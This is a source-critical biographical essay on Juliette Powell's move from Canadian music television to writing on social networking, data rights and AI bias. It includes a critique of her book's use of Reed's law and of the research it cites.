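# Juliette Powell's career: from television host to teacher and consultant on responsible AI

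## Who was Juliette Powell, and what did she do in television?

Juliette Powell (22 June 1970 – 3 June 2025) was an American-Canadian television presenter who became an author, teacher and adviser on technology. She died suddenly of acute bacterial meningitis in New York at 54. People who read about AI responsibility know her mainly for *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a book on bias, data ownership and accountability in AI systems that she wrote with the editor Art Kleiner. She also taught at New York University and ran a consultancy with Kleiner. Many Canadians remember her for presenting music television in the 1990s, first in Montreal and then in Toronto, after she became the first Black woman to win the Miss Canada pageant.

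Most of what the public can read about Powell's television years comes from obituaries, and several of them share an origin. Her friends wrote the fullest one, Online Tribute's *Juliette Powell*, a memorial page with a timeline and messages from people who knew her. Nick Logan of CBC News quoted it in *Juliette Powell, a former MuchMusic host and first Black Miss Canada, dead*, an obituary reposted by the blogger davidraymondamos3 (2025), and Global News' *Former MuchMusic VJ Juliette Powell dies at 54* also quotes it. Where these three agree on a date or a motive, the agreement may well come from a single source. A Canadian Press reporter, in iNFOnews' *Juliette Powell, ravishing MuchMusic host turned insightful tech critic, dies at 54*, and CTV News interviewed former colleagues, which makes their accounts more useful.

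### Miss Canada

Powell was born in Manhattan and moved to Montreal at eight with her French-Canadian mother. She came second in the Miss Montreal pageant, then won Miss Canada on 31 October 1988, at 18. Most accounts date the win to 1989 because the title was for that year. She represented Canada at Miss Universe in May 1989. Johanne Bourgie, a designer who had hired her as a model, recalled on the memorial wall that she had lent Powell clothes for the national contest.

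Her friends write that she wanted "to challenge racial biases in beauty pageants". An older and more specific version appears in *bitched out*, a 2001 profile in The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper. According to the profile, Powell had been a very shy girl until she learned of a woman who had faced discrimination over her skin colour in the Miss Montreal pageant, and after much thought she decided to compete herself. The writer plainly disliked Powell and had no interest in flattering her, which makes the account somewhat more credible. But the story presumably came from Powell, more than a decade after the event, and neither the student reporter nor the obituary writers identify the other woman. It is best read as the reason Powell consistently gave for a decision that nobody else has documented.

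Whatever the motive, the crown made her known, and television jobs followed.

### Music television in two languages

Juliette Powell became a VJ (video jockey) at MusiquePlus, a Montreal music channel, in 1992 and hosted its weekly dance music show, "Bouge de là!", while studying finance and business at McGill University. MusiquePlus was the French-language sister station of MuchMusic in Toronto, which was roughly Canada's equivalent of MTV and broadcast music videos, interviews and live shows. VJs on both channels introduced the videos and interviewed guests.

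It is not entirely clear how she got the job. The Varsity's reporter wrote that she broke in "through the back door" and went on to host three of the network's highest-rated shows; the obituary writers name only the one. Moses Znaimer, who founded the station, posted after her death that her "sass" and "smarts" had struck him, but he could not recall whether she had challenged him for the job or he had offered it first. Both versions suggest that she did not wait for an invitation. So does her advice to the student reporter, who hoped to interview Znaimer. Powell said that in the reporter's place, she would have asked to use his washroom and then sneaked into his office to look around.

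Philippe Fehmiu, a broadcaster who worked with her for four years, described her to CTV News as "curious" and said she liked to provoke conversation to learn things. Mitch Joel, who later became a marketing writer, was trying to break into the music business at the same time. In Six Pixels of Separation's *Orbiting Juliette Powell*, he writes that she could light up a room and ask a question that made everyone pause. He admits that she intimidated him.

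Powell was one of the few people of colour on air, and CTV reported, without giving details, that some viewers responded with racist comments. Fehmiu recalled that she answered them by expressing her African descent "in a proud and loud kind of way". He was unsure about his own African background at the time and said he learned from their discussions about it. On the memorial wall, a Black woman who signed as Lyssa V wrote that it meant a lot to see someone who resembled her on MusiquePlus in the 1990s, and that VJs of various origins followed Powell onto the channel. AfroToronto collected similar tributes, including one from a fan who credited Powell with their belief that a Black woman could thrive in Canadian media. These tributes, written in grief, show that some viewers saw her presence as significant, but they cannot show how far she changed hiring at either station.

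In 1996 she moved to Toronto and MuchMusic, where she hosted two shows. "French Kiss" brought French-language music to an English-language channel, with Powell presenting in both languages. "Electric Circus" was the bigger job. It was a live dance party on Friday nights, broadcast from an open studio downtown, with fashionably dressed dancers and the club hits of the moment. Powell took it over from Monica Deol, who had hosted it for years. (One friend's tribute has Powell helping to create the show, which cannot be right.)

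Powell interviewed people in a crowd, moving around the studio floor with a wireless microphone while music played and people danced around her. She often put her arms around the people she was talking to, and there was little room for a script. Tony Young, who worked at MuchMusic as the VJ Master T, told the Canadian Press that in this format "You have to be warm, you have to give of yourself," and he thought she had handled it very well. Nam Kiwanuka, who arrived as an intern in 1999 and sat at the next desk, remembered that "when you spoke to her, you were the only person in the room", and that visiting stars seemed more taken with Powell than she was with them. These tributes need some discounting because her former colleagues gave them to reporters in the week of her death, but they consistently praised her attention to whoever was in front of her more than her looks or her knowledge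 of music.

At least one of Powell's MuchMusic assignments dealt directly with racism. On 3 March 1999, she and Geneviève Borne of MusiquePlus co-hosted an awards programme in English and French, according to *1999 Racism. Stop It! Awards on Much Music* (1999), a page on a Toronto community website. The programme showed ten anti-racism videos, winners of a national competition run by the federal immigration department, between performances by Canadian bands and the rapper Maestro. The page mistakenly calls her "Juliette Lewis" in places, but it is one of the few records of her television work that does not rely on people's recollections after her death.

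### From dance music to business news

Powell left "Electric Circus" in 2000. She opened a bottle of champagne on air, then she and the dancers rushed out of the studio and danced in the street. She told viewers that she was staying in television as a business reporter at CablePulse 24, a Toronto news channel now called CP24. She insisted that the two jobs were not so different "because money is very sexy, too".

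The better-supported date for Powell's move from "Electric Circus" to CablePulse 24 is 2000. The Canadian Press describes her farewell broadcast in detail and quotes her on what came next, and Logan's CBC obituary also has her on "Electric Circus" until 2000 and at the news channel afterwards. Her friends' timeline and Global News both give 1999 as the start of the CablePulse 24 job, though Global News quite possibly took the date from the timeline. Both dates could be right if she did some business reporting while still appearing on "Electric Circus" on Friday nights.

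Andria Case, a broadcaster herself, wrote on the memorial wall that very few people made that switch, "or were allowed to make" it. Powell was better prepared for it than her image suggested, having studied finance and business at McGill and, during her MuchMusic years, economics at the University of Toronto. Borne told CTV that Powell's career after MusiquePlus was more representative of who she was, because she knew business and finance.

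David Cohen, an author Powell interviewed at CablePulse 24, described how she worked. They went over the questions beforehand so that he would know what to expect. Powell then did more research on her own and, during the recording, added several questions he had not seen, to get him talking candidly. Cohen wrote that this worked and that he talked about things they had not prepared. The technique was more deliberate than her ease on the dance floor might suggest, and it probably helped her later, when her work consisted largely of getting executives and engineers to talk.

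### Her own company

Powell told the student reporter that her goal was to "own and operate her own television network". She never did, but she founded a media production and consulting company, Powell International Entertainment Inc. (PIE Inc.).

It is uncertain when Powell founded the company. Online Tribute gives 1999, the same year it gives for her CablePulse 24 job. But Robert Florida wrote in a 2018 Columbia University profile, *General Studies Student Aims to Create a Repository for Data at Columbia*, that she founded it at 19. That would be between June 1989 and June 1990, around the end of her reign as Miss Canada and before her first known television job. Florida had evidently talked to Powell, while her obituaries were written after her death. However, the work credited to the company clearly belongs to a later period.

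There are ways to reconcile the two, but they are guesses. Powell may have set up a small company to handle her bookings as Miss Canada, then put it to another use a decade later. Or "1999" may have become "19" between an interview and the printed page. A company registration or a news report from the time would settle the matter, but none of the published accounts cites one. The safer date for the company's start as a working television producer is 1999.

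Its output is even harder to establish. Florida and the obituary writers name Nelson Mandela, Richard Branson and Steven Spielberg as subjects, and the obituaries add Janet Jackson, but none of them gives a title, broadcaster or date for any of the features. Logan calls them "feature interviews", which Powell could have made independently or as part of her television jobs. Some may survive in a broadcaster's archive, but for now we know little about what she produced beyond the names of people she is said to have met.

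The lists of Powell's productions leave out the one that a witness describes best, a television pilot about creativity in Turkey. Taffi Laing, a videographer, met Powell outside Znaimer's office when Powell had just arrived from Montreal. Seven years later, in about 2003, Powell called to ask for help with the pilot. They met in Rome, crossed Italy by bus and took a ferry to Izmir, then filmed street musicians, artists and poets as far as Cappadocia and Istanbul. Laing remembers that Powell ran the shoot with "a producer's precision" but that it was also a little chaotic. Laing does not mention PIE Inc. or say whether the pilot aired.

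### The 2001 conference against racism

In 2001 Powell also went to Durban, South Africa, for the United Nations' World Conference against Racism. Florida wrote that she attended as a youth delegate and co-authored the media section of the UN "Plan of Action" there. Her friends repeat the claim of co-authorship and say her serious engagement with technology and ethics began with that work.

The conference did adopt a section on the media. In the official Programme of Action, which the United Nations published, paragraphs 140 to 147 cover "information, communication and the media, including new technologies". They give the internet a lot of room for a text of 2001. The governments welcomed it as a fast and far-reaching means of combating racism, and they worried about people using it to spread ideas of racial superiority. They then proposed two sorts of remedy:

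- **Voluntary rules.** Media organisations, including advertisers, should adopt an ethical code and regulate themselves, with the aim of portraying people fairly and employing a more diverse staff. Internet service providers should write their own codes of conduct against racist messages and set up bodies to mediate.
- **Law.** States should impose legal sanctions for incitement to racial hatred online, in line with human rights law, and train their law enforcement authorities to deal with racist material.

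Much later, Powell wrote her Columbia thesis on whether companies can regulate their own use of AI. The similarity between that topic and these paragraphs is weak evidence that she contributed to them, because voluntary codes were a familiar idea in media policy well before Durban, and plenty of other people there could have proposed them.

The section names no drafters, which is normal for a text that government delegates negotiated line by line while campaigners lobbied them over the wording. Powell could have supplied language that a delegation then adopted, and some people would call that co-authoring. Or she may have helped to write the young people's document instead of the official one. Young delegates held a Youth Summit in Durban on 26 and 27 August, just before the main conference, and adopted their own declaration and "Plan of Action", while the governments' text is a "Programme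 of Action". Florida and Powell's friends all say "Plan of Action", and Florida calls her a youth delegate. She was 31, which is old for a youth delegate, though perhaps not too old. The UN press release on the summit's report, United Nations' *Combat Racism by Changing World with Children, UN Agency Heads Say* (2001), names none of the young participants, so it doesn't show whether she was one of them. It is quite believable that she took part in Durban, but the claim that she co-wrote the UN's media section rests on her own side's account.

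Her friends add that Durban led to advisory roles with the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the World Bank. There is a first-hand account of at least the World Bank work. Alejandro Caballero wrote on the memorial wall, without giving dates, that he and Powell had worked closely together on education case studies at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business. He remembered her as professional, friendly and a great writer.

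## What did "33 Million People in the Room" argue, and does it hold up?

In about 2004, after more than a decade of interviewing people on television, Juliette Powell formed The Gathering Think Tank, a network of young leaders in technology, media, policy and art. In December 2008, FT Press published her first book, *33 Million People in the Room* (copyright 2009), a short guide to social networking for businesses. Much of its practical advice still makes sense, but the number in the title rests on a misunderstanding, and the research Powell cited supports less than she claimed.

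### A book that was meant to be about someone else

It is hard to tell exactly what The Gathering was. An Adweek reporter who talked to Powell at her book party described it as a host of small conferences in the spirit of TED, the annual technology, entertainment and design conference. Powell had worked with TED's founder, Richard Saul Wurman, so she knew the model well. getAbstract's summary for executives, *33 Million People in the Room*, describes The Gathering as an invitation-only forum. Neither account includes how often it met or who came.

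It did lead her to Napier Collyns. Collyns had spent thirty years as an energy executive, and in 1987 he co-founded Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that brought business leaders together with artists, scientists and other outside thinkers to plan for different futures. In his foreword to Powell's book, he recalls that a mutual acquaintance introduced them by email and told him that The Gathering was a twenty-first-century GBN and that Powell was "the next generation Napier Collyns".

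Powell taught Collyns and his colleagues to use the new social networking tools, and he writes in the foreword that he wanted her to write the book so that others could learn the same things. He also tells readers that she would be happy to coach their companies, so the foreword is partly an advertisement, but it is good first-hand evidence of how the two met.

The book "was originally supposed to be about Napier Collyns", according to Ross Dawson's *Notes from Conversation with Juliette Powell*, which he took in Sydney during her book tour. Dawson knew Powell through Collyns, who later introduced her to Art Kleiner. The notes also suggest why the subject may have changed. Collyns was still flying around the world to connect people, which few people can afford to do, whereas anyone could join an online network. Powell ended up writing about how ordinary businesspeople could do some of what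 Collyns did without paying to travel.

### From contacts to money

Powell's argument starts with the people her readers already know. "Online social networks are no substitute for face-to-face interactions," she writes in her first chapter. She thinks the sites are useful because they show people the network they already have, including colleagues they have lost touch with, and then let them reach friends of friends. Dawson's notes include the offline example that information in broadcasting flows mainly through the make-up room. He does not record who said it, but Powell had spent years in television.

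She then explains how contacts become money, in a chapter with the title "Social Capital → Cultural Capital → Financial Capital". Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and the communications consultant Andrea Weckerle define the first two terms in a second foreword:

- **Social capital** is a person's network of relationships and whatever resources those relationships give access to.
- **Cultural capital** is the influence that a person gains from knowledge, experience and connections.

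Both are supposed to lead eventually to financial capital by helping a person earn more. The book's index has an entry for Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who made these terms famous. Powell turned his explanation of how privileged groups keep their advantages into advice on how to gain such advantages.

People only help those they trust, so Powell puts two chapters on trust before the one on capital. The first is about authenticity, and its main example is Gary Vaynerchuk, who worked in his parents' wine shop in New Jersey. As a boy he trained his palate on dirt, grass and rocks because his parents would not let him drink, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 5 The Need For Authenticity*. He filmed himself at his worktable with a small video camera, recommending wines in his own unpolished way, and viewers began buying from his website.

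The second is about what Powell calls the feedback loop. O'Reilly's *Chapter 6 The Feedback Loop* opens with the business journalist Sarah Lacy. In March 2008 she interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, the 23-year-old head of Facebook, on stage at the South by Southwest Interactive festival. The audience turned on Lacy, and the criticism spread online. Digital Natives' *Twittering and Digging in Action at SXSWi* (2008), a Harvard blog post from that week, predicted that nobody would remember the talk for what it revealed about Facebook. According to a reader on Goodreads' *33 Million People in the Room*, Powell's lesson is that a company should answer both praise and complaints, because if it stays silent, its customers hear only from each other and the mood tends to get worse.

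The later chapters apply these ideas to whole companies. Customers can spread a company's message, as they did with Dove's "Campaign for Real Beauty", or design its products, as they did for the T-shirt maker Threadless. Employees can also pool what they know, as in Powell's example of the wiki at the Geek Squad, the repair service of the electronics chain Best Buy.

This is sensible advice, but Powell picked her cases because they were successes, and some of them have other explanations. For example, she gives three reasons for the online success of Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. First, the campaign spent 10 to 20 times as much as its rivals on banner ads and sponsored links. Second, the ads led to a form for event invitations, and only people who had filled it in saw a request for a donation. Third, Obama understood the online world. The second reason fits her theory, since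 the campaign built a relationship before it asked for money. But the first reason is heavy spending, and in her chain money is supposed to come at the end.

Vaynerchuk's case has a similar problem, because by his own account most of the business existed before he started his video show. Powell's publisher reissued the case separately as Powell (2010), *Social Media as Your New Business Platform*, and promoted it as the story of how he "used social media to build a business". But Vaynerchuk told Big Think that the online shop he launched in 1997 had taken the family business from a couple of million dollars a year to 50 or 60 million, and that he started the show because he wanted to do something like that again. The show clearly made him famous, and it may well have sold a great deal of wine.

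### The studies of well-connected executives

For firmer support than anecdotes, Powell turned to a study by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that used data from the company BoardEx. By her account, the researchers followed more than 2,000 firms and 30,000 executives from 2000 to 2006. They found that firms at the centre of the business network get more information, so they make better decisions and investments and earn more.

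Powell does not give the study's title, but it is almost certainly an early version of *Corporate Finance Policies and Social Networks* (Fracassi, 2017). That paper covers 2,059 firms and 30,860 executives and directors, though its data run from 1999 to 2009. It uses BoardEx data and, like the study Powell describes, examines what happens when a well-connected director dies. UCLA centres helped to fund *External Networking*, a related paper by Fracassi and a colleague.

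BoardEx is a research company that compiles biographies of executives, mostly from what companies have to disclose, not the "corporate social networking platform" that Powell describes. Fracassi counted two people as connected if they sat on the same board or management team, had done so in the past, had graduated from the same school within a year of each other, or were active in the same club or charity. The study did not involve Facebook or LinkedIn.

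He then worked out how much each company would normally invest given its circumstances, and checked whether connected companies departed from that norm in similar ways. He found that social ties made the investment of a typical pair of companies only about 3% more similar. When a director who linked two companies died, their investments became less similar than they did after the death of a director who had not linked them. This is decent evidence that executives influence each other, though Fracassi warns that directors with such links may differ from the rest in other ways.

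Companies near the centre of the network also had higher profits and market values, which is the result Powell cared about, but Fracassi calls this evidence "only suggestive". Able managers could run better companies and also collect more connections, even if the connections did nothing for the company. Powell presented the link as cause and effect. The draft she read may have been less careful than the published paper, but the data could not have settled the question then either.

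Better evidence for Powell's argument came later. Faia, Mayer and Pezone studied an Italian ban on certain shared directorships, which changed the links between companies for reasons that had little to do with their performance. Firms that became more central as a result gained value. Powell may therefore have been right about boardrooms, but a corner shop with a Facebook page is a very different case, and neither study covers it.

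She also cites "researchers Nguyen and Dang" on the French business elite. This is evidently one person, Bang Dang Nguyen, who discussed his research in Cambridge Judge Business School's *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2012). Powell reports correctly that well-connected chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance and more likely to find good new ones, but she treats this as another reason to network. Nguyen called it "shocking, a huge failure". He found that a connected chief executive was almost three times less likely to be fired for the same poor results, and that companies with closely connected boards were more likely to underperform others than to outperform them. Powell wrote for companies as well as individuals, so she should have noticed that the connections that helped executives were bad for shareholders.

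### What are the 33 million?

The title comes from a scene in which two people sit down to lunch at a restaurant and put their phones on the table. Powell supposes that they and the contacts in their phones make up a network of 25 people, and says that such a network has 33 million possible connections and subgroups under Reed's law. She adds that five more people would raise the figure to a billion.

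Reed's law, which Powell credits to the internet pioneer David Reed, is the claim that the value of a network in which people can form groups grows exponentially with its membership, because the number of possible groups does. Each of 25 people can be either in or out of a group, so there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible selections. One of these is empty and 25 contain a single person, which leaves 33,554,406 groups of two or more. Each newcomer doubles the number of selections, because every existing selection can either include that person or leave them out. For 30 people the total is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

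Powell's numbers are right, but they are numbers of groups. The 25 people "in the room" are two people who are actually there and 23 phone contacts. If we count connections in the usual sense, as pairs who could talk to each other, there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300.

The bigger mistake is to treat every possible group as valuable. Powell infers from the number of groups that each new member of a network "doubles its value", and then extends the argument to revenue. Each of the 25 people belongs to nearly 16.8 million possible groups, and spending one minute on each would take almost 32 years without sleep.

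Powell saw part of the problem, conceding that not every possible subgroup "will emerge and be fruitful" and that the connections that do form are what matter. Her own example, a networking site for medical researchers called BioMedExperts, shows how large this concession is. The site had 1.4 million experts and about 12 million connections between them, which software had drawn from their publications. Each expert had about 17 connections on average, and roughly one in every 80,000 possible pairs was connected. The number of possible groups among 1.4 million people has more than 420,000 digits.

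Critics had already attacked a much more modest claim. Under Metcalfe's law, named after Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, a network's value grows with the square of its size, roughly as the number of pairs of members does. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argued that even this growth is too fast, because most connections are worth very little. Suppose a person's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the most valuable one, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value of that person's contacts then grows only like the logarithm of their number. In Powell's network of 25, a person's 24 contacts would together be worth less than four times as much as the best one alone. Adding this up over all n members gives a network value that grows like n log n.

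The three rules give very different results when a network of 25 people grows:

| Value grows like | From 25 to 30 people | From 25 to 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| n log n (Odlyzko and Tilly) | 1.27 times | 2.4 times |
| n² (Metcalfe's law) | 1.44 times | 4 times |
| 2ⁿ (Reed's law) | 32 times | 33.6 million times |

For years the argument was mostly about assumptions. Metcalfe admitted in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that nobody had tested his law numerically, and he challenged his critics to test theirs. Brad Templeton complained that the critics had no examples of anyone valuing a company by Reed's law or by their own n log n rule.

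Zhang and colleagues (2015) later compared the rules with figures from Facebook and Tencent, the Chinese social media company, and found that Metcalfe's law fitted. The essayist Gwern, in *Metcalfe's Law* (2023), concludes that Odlyzko and Tilly were wrong, but notes that Tilly still disagrees. The fit does not prove that new members caused the growth, since a company's revenue can rise for other reasons, such as better advertising software. It also supports only n² growth, which is far slower than 2ⁿ. If each new member doubled the network's value, every ten sign-ups would have made Facebook about a thousand times more valuable.

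These problems barely weaken Powell's practical advice, which needs only the ordinary idea that acquaintances can be useful. The book's title depends on Reed's law, but almost nothing else in it does.

### What readers thought, and what was missing

O'Reilly reproduces endorsements of the book from Howard Rheingold, a writer on online communities, who called it "the best quick guide I've seen", and from Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, where Powell later taught too. These endorsements are advertising, and some of the book's supporters had a personal connection to it. Wales wrote a foreword and is the subject of one of its case studies, and Powell was a consultant to Wikipedia, according to the publisher's sales page on InformIT.

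Ordinary readers were less impressed. The book's 109 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.4 out of 5. Beginners tended to like it, but several readers who already used social media learned little from it. One who liked Powell's ideas complained that she gave no specific steps for carrying them out, and thought a novice would finish with "more questions than answers". Another, who had borrowed the book from a library to find further reading, found no bibliography, which is a real fault in a book that relies on research its readers might want to look up. getAbstract, however, recommended it as an "excellent basic travel guide".

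The most interesting complaint is in *Book Review- 33 Million People in the Room* (2009), by a blogger who hoped to start a web design company. He found the book very helpful but wanted a "what not to do" section. The publisher had promised that Powell would show readers "how to avoid crucial pitfalls". The complaint is a little unfair, because the feedback chapter includes a cautionary tale about PriceRitePhoto, a camera shop that got into a public fight with a customer. But that tale is about a danger to the shop, and Powell had much less to say about dangers to the people who use social networks. Privacy and security each have one index entry, both for pages 40 and 41, at the end of a chapter on making social networks work for you. An index is a crude measure, but two pages is very little when Powell urges readers to put their working lives online.

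Privacy did come up on her tour. In Sydney, Dawson noted somebody's worry that people were used to keeping family, friends and work apart, and that now "whatever we reveal is visible to all". Powell was still mostly enthusiastic. In The Big Idea's *X|Media|Lab* (2009), an interview before a workshop in Auckland, she said that cheap phones would give people in poorer countries the same access, and that digital technology would help lift the world out of the financial crisis. Asked about "social media indigestion", she said it was only beginning. She cited Zuckerberg's observation that people seemed to share twice as much on Facebook every year, and suggested that 2009 might be the year of the personal brand assistant, whose sole job would be to post about their employer around the clock. She did not mention who would control all that information, a question she took up a few years later.

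## How did she move from social networks to data rights and AI?

When Juliette Powell toured with her book in 2009, she was enthusiastic about people sharing more of themselves online. By the end of 2012 she was working on a campaign for people to control their own data, and in 2017 she joined a group drafting a standard on biased algorithms. The dates of these steps are fairly clear, but her role in them often isn't, because her biographies tend to name an important organisation and leave out her job there.

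### The e-G8

The e-G8 was a conference about the internet held in Paris on 24 and 25 May 2011, just before the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, met in Deauville. According to DW, the advertising company Publicis organised it at the request of the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy. The organisers (e-G8 Forum, 2011) counted more than 1,500 participants, though a blogger for Global Voices (2011) reported at least 600.

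A delegation of six then spent an hour with the G8 leaders: Maurice Lévy, who ran Publicis, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Eric Schmidt of Google and the heads of three other companies. Powell was not in it, so her friends overstate her role when they write in the Online Tribute timeline that she took part by "advising G8 leaders". Her biography on Simon Fraser University's *KEY Presents* (2017), the web page for a lecture she gave there, makes the more modest claim that she "began working with the E-G8" in 2011. Even that makes the E-G8 sound like a permanent body, when it was an event that the organisers had put together in about eight weeks.

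She doesn't seem to have been on the main panels about her subjects either. The e-G8 Forum's summaries, *The Internet & Society* (2011), *Be Here Now* (2011) and *The Disrupters* (2011), list the speakers for one of the six plenary sessions and six of the nine workshops, and Powell is not among them. She may have spoken at another session, helped behind the scenes or simply attended.

One of those workshops, "The Data Dilemma", covered a subject close to her next work. The participants concluded that people should control their personal data, decide who has access to it and be able to opt in or out of tracking. They also concluded that most users did not know how many organisations were collecting and selling information about them. They wanted governments to set only minimal rules, as one would expect from a panel made up largely of technology and advertising executives. Campaigners complained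 that the organisers had shut them out, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *The IT Industry's Mixed Message To Group Of 8 In Deauville* (2011). The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who spoke at the forum and on a panel of civil society groups, told governments to be suspicious when established companies ask for regulation.

### We the Data

Powell's work with TED led to her next project, We the Data, a website on how people can control and benefit from their personal data. She had already helped to produce TED's conferences by 2010, according to We Media's *Meet Juliette Powell*, a participant biography from that year. Robert Florida wrote in his Columbia University profile that she became a TED mentor in 2011 and focused on talks about emerging technologies. She co-founded We the Data in partnership with Intel Labs, the chip maker's research arm.

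"Co-founded" may not be the best word for Powell's role in We The Data. The designer who runs the blog swissmiss wrote in *We The Data* (2012) that the project came from a group of friends, TED Fellows and people at Intel Labs, which could include Powell. But in SiliconANGLE's *When Data is Literally a Matter of Life and Death* (2012), David Gurman, who spoke for the project with Eric Berlow, traced it to a conversation with two Intel researchers, Brandon Barnett and John Sherry. Berlow credited Powell and the writer Emily Aiken with being "instrumental in helping engage with a broader audience". That job was important, since both men admitted that they found the project very hard to explain, and it suited a former television presenter. Their account also suggests that Powell joined a project that others had started.

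Gurman and Berlow wanted to "democratize data", meaning that people should keep more control over the data they generate and get more out of it than targeted advertising. They worried that a citizen journalist who films a violent event on a phone could go to prison for it, and that a company could use somebody's data to refuse them insurance or a small business loan. Gurman wanted people to be able to choose when to be visible and to stay anonymous when they needed to.

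To decide which problems mattered most, the team asked experts instead of writing its own list. The process had three steps:

1. Experts named the obstacles to democratizing data, which produced about 90 challenges.
2. In an app called MAPPR, each expert picked a few challenges they knew about and compared them with all the others. They recorded whether solving one would affect another, in which direction, and whether the effect would be good or bad.
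3. The team combined the answers into a network and looked for challenges that would help to solve many others but that few others would help to solve.

The third step is a clever way to look for the problems worth solving first, whereas a simple vote finds the ones most experts have heard of. But the results depend on the quality of the answers. An expert who picked five challenges out of 90 would have had 435 pairs to consider, and a link could go on the map because one person believed in it. Berlow called both the challenges and the links "fuzzy concepts". The map is best read as a summary of what these experts believed.

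We the Data's themes included digital trust and the openness of platforms, according to a short note by Tactical Tech, an organisation that works on technology and activism. The project was meant to set an agenda. Berlow said he would count it a success if a wide audience understood the problem, and he left "creative action" for a later stage.

Intel, a $53-billion-a-year company, paid for the website, which had pictures of raised fists and stories comparing Facebook to Exxon Mobil, according to *Intel Fuels a Rebellion Around Your Data* (MIT Technology Review, 2013). Intel had a business reason to like the message, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Ken Anderson, the anthropologist in charge of Intel's research on the "data economy", thought that control of personal data might pass to individuals, just as mainframes had given way to personal computers, and Intel made the chips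 for most personal computers.

The same article contains the best objection to the project's economic side. One person's data is worth very little alone, and a single user was worth only about $5 a year to Facebook. Hilary Mason, then chief data scientist at the social media company Bit.ly, compared pricing one person's data to pricing one unmatched shoe. Gam Dias, who ran a consultancy, doubted that he would do much with his data if he had it, because "I already know who I am and what I want." These objections don't weaken the case for privacy, since a prisoner's phone records may matter enormously to the prisoner whatever their market price. But they are a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as Powell later did, that people will earn money from their data.

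### From personal data to biased algorithms

By 2017 Powell had founded Turing AI, which Florida described as a commercial offshoot of We the Data that helped government agencies and companies improve their use of data. He also wrote that Canada's employment and social development department had recently hired the company to "streamline and improve its use of data science", but he didn't give the contract's value or results. Canadian departments publish their contracts above $10,000, so it should be possible to confirm the job, though perhaps not the results.

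With Turing AI, Powell moved from advocating for the people whose data is collected, as We the Data had done, to working for the organisations that collect it. The two kinds of work can be compatible, since people benefit when a department handles their data more carefully. But "streamline" refers to efficiency, and nothing in Florida's account suggests that citizens gained any control over their data.

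Bias became a second theme in 2016, when Powell gave a talk called "It's About Time We Challenge Our Unconscious Biases" at TEDxStLouisWomen. TEDx events are organised by local volunteers under licence from TED, though her friends call it a TED Talk. The title is about prejudice in people. She explicitly connected bias to machines in a 2018 essay for a Columbia course, writing that "whoever codes the system, codes his views into the system". She also argued from experience, telling Florida that she was often the only woman in the room when she advised executives and engineers on data projects. She thought that technology built largely by white men was likely to be biased.

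That partly explains biased software, but even a diverse team can build a biased system if it uses records of past discrimination as training data. Powell knew this, because she also argued that researchers needed data from every social group.

In 2017 she joined a working group at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, that was writing a standard on algorithmic bias. This was almost certainly the group behind IEEE 7003, which the association published in early 2025. The standard tells developers how to look for unfair bias in their systems and document what they did about it. Such groups have many members, and neither Florida nor the Simon Fraser biography describes what Powell contributed, but her membership is good evidence that she took the subject seriously before she finished her degree. It also gave her firsthand experience of one form of self-regulation, since IEEE standards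 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### Columbia and the "datapreneurs"

In her late forties Powell enrolled at Columbia University's School of General Studies, the undergraduate college for people who have interrupted their education. She graduated in 2020 with a Bachelor of Arts in sociology and the highest honours.

Her most ambitious student project was the Datapreneur Initiative, which she was planning in 2018 as an independent study with a grant from the Kenan Charitable Trust. According to Florida, Powell would train "datapreneurs" to collect data from students, researchers and people in neighbourhoods near the university. Participants would opt in and supply their data through apps, and the datapreneurs would earn money for collecting it. The data would go into a repository that researchers and local residents could search. Powell compared this to eBay, except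 that she did not intend to make a profit.

It is not entirely clear who would be paid. The datapreneurs certainly would, but in the eBay comparison people also receive money for uploading their own data. Who would pay them is even less clear. On eBay the buyer pays, but if researchers and residents could search the repository for free, it would need ongoing funding from grants or the university.

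Powell wanted "all kinds of data on all kinds of subjects", from eye movements during video games to how people felt during the day. She planned a special effort to include minority groups, because data about them is often lacking. She was also working with Columbia Law School on security. She meant this breadth of data to make the repository useful to as many people as possible, but it also made the plan harder to reconcile with her principles. Someone who agrees to share their moods with a psychologist has not obviously agreed to share them with whoever later searches the platform. And if the fee is attractive, the people who most need money will be the most likely to give up their privacy, which is uncomfortably close to the "dataploitation" she wanted to end.

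Florida described the initiative as a plan, and it may never have become more than that. Neither her friends' obituary nor Juliette Powell's *About*, a later biography on her website, mentions it. Both describe many of her other achievements, so they would probably have included a working platform, though they could easily have left out a small pilot.

### Did the Finns get paid for their data?

The model for the initiative was S Group, a Finnish network of retail and service companies with more than 1,600 outlets. Powell visited Helsinki to study it and worked on a teaching case about it under Wouter Dessein, an economist at Columbia Business School. According to her, about 3 million Finns, more than 80% of the working-age population, took part in a scheme that paid them for their data. When they used a loyalty card or logged in through an app, S Group recorded their purchases and paid up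 to 5% of what they spent back into their S Group bank accounts. She called this "a virtuous cycle of data, disposable income, goodwill, and trust".

The payment looks much more like an ordinary customer bonus. S Group is a customer-owned co-operative, and retail co-operatives have returned part of their members' spending since the nineteenth century, long before anyone analysed shopping data by computer.

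The bonus also depends on how much people spend, and has little to do with how much they reveal. At the full 5%, somebody who buys a sofa for €1,000 gets €50 back and reveals only that they wanted a sofa. Somebody who spends €200 over fifty small grocery trips gets €10 and reveals what they eat, when they shop and perhaps whether they have a baby. If S Group were buying data, it would be paying more to the customer who reveals less. The bonus is also large as a price for data. At that rate, only about €100 of shopping earns roughly what a user was worth to Facebook in the whole of 2013.

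Powell was still right that there is an exchange, since members must let S Group record their purchases to get the bonus, and S Group presumably finds the records useful. But a shop can afford to return 5% because it makes money on what it sells. Her repository would have had only the data to sell, so the Finnish example is weak evidence that it could have covered its costs.

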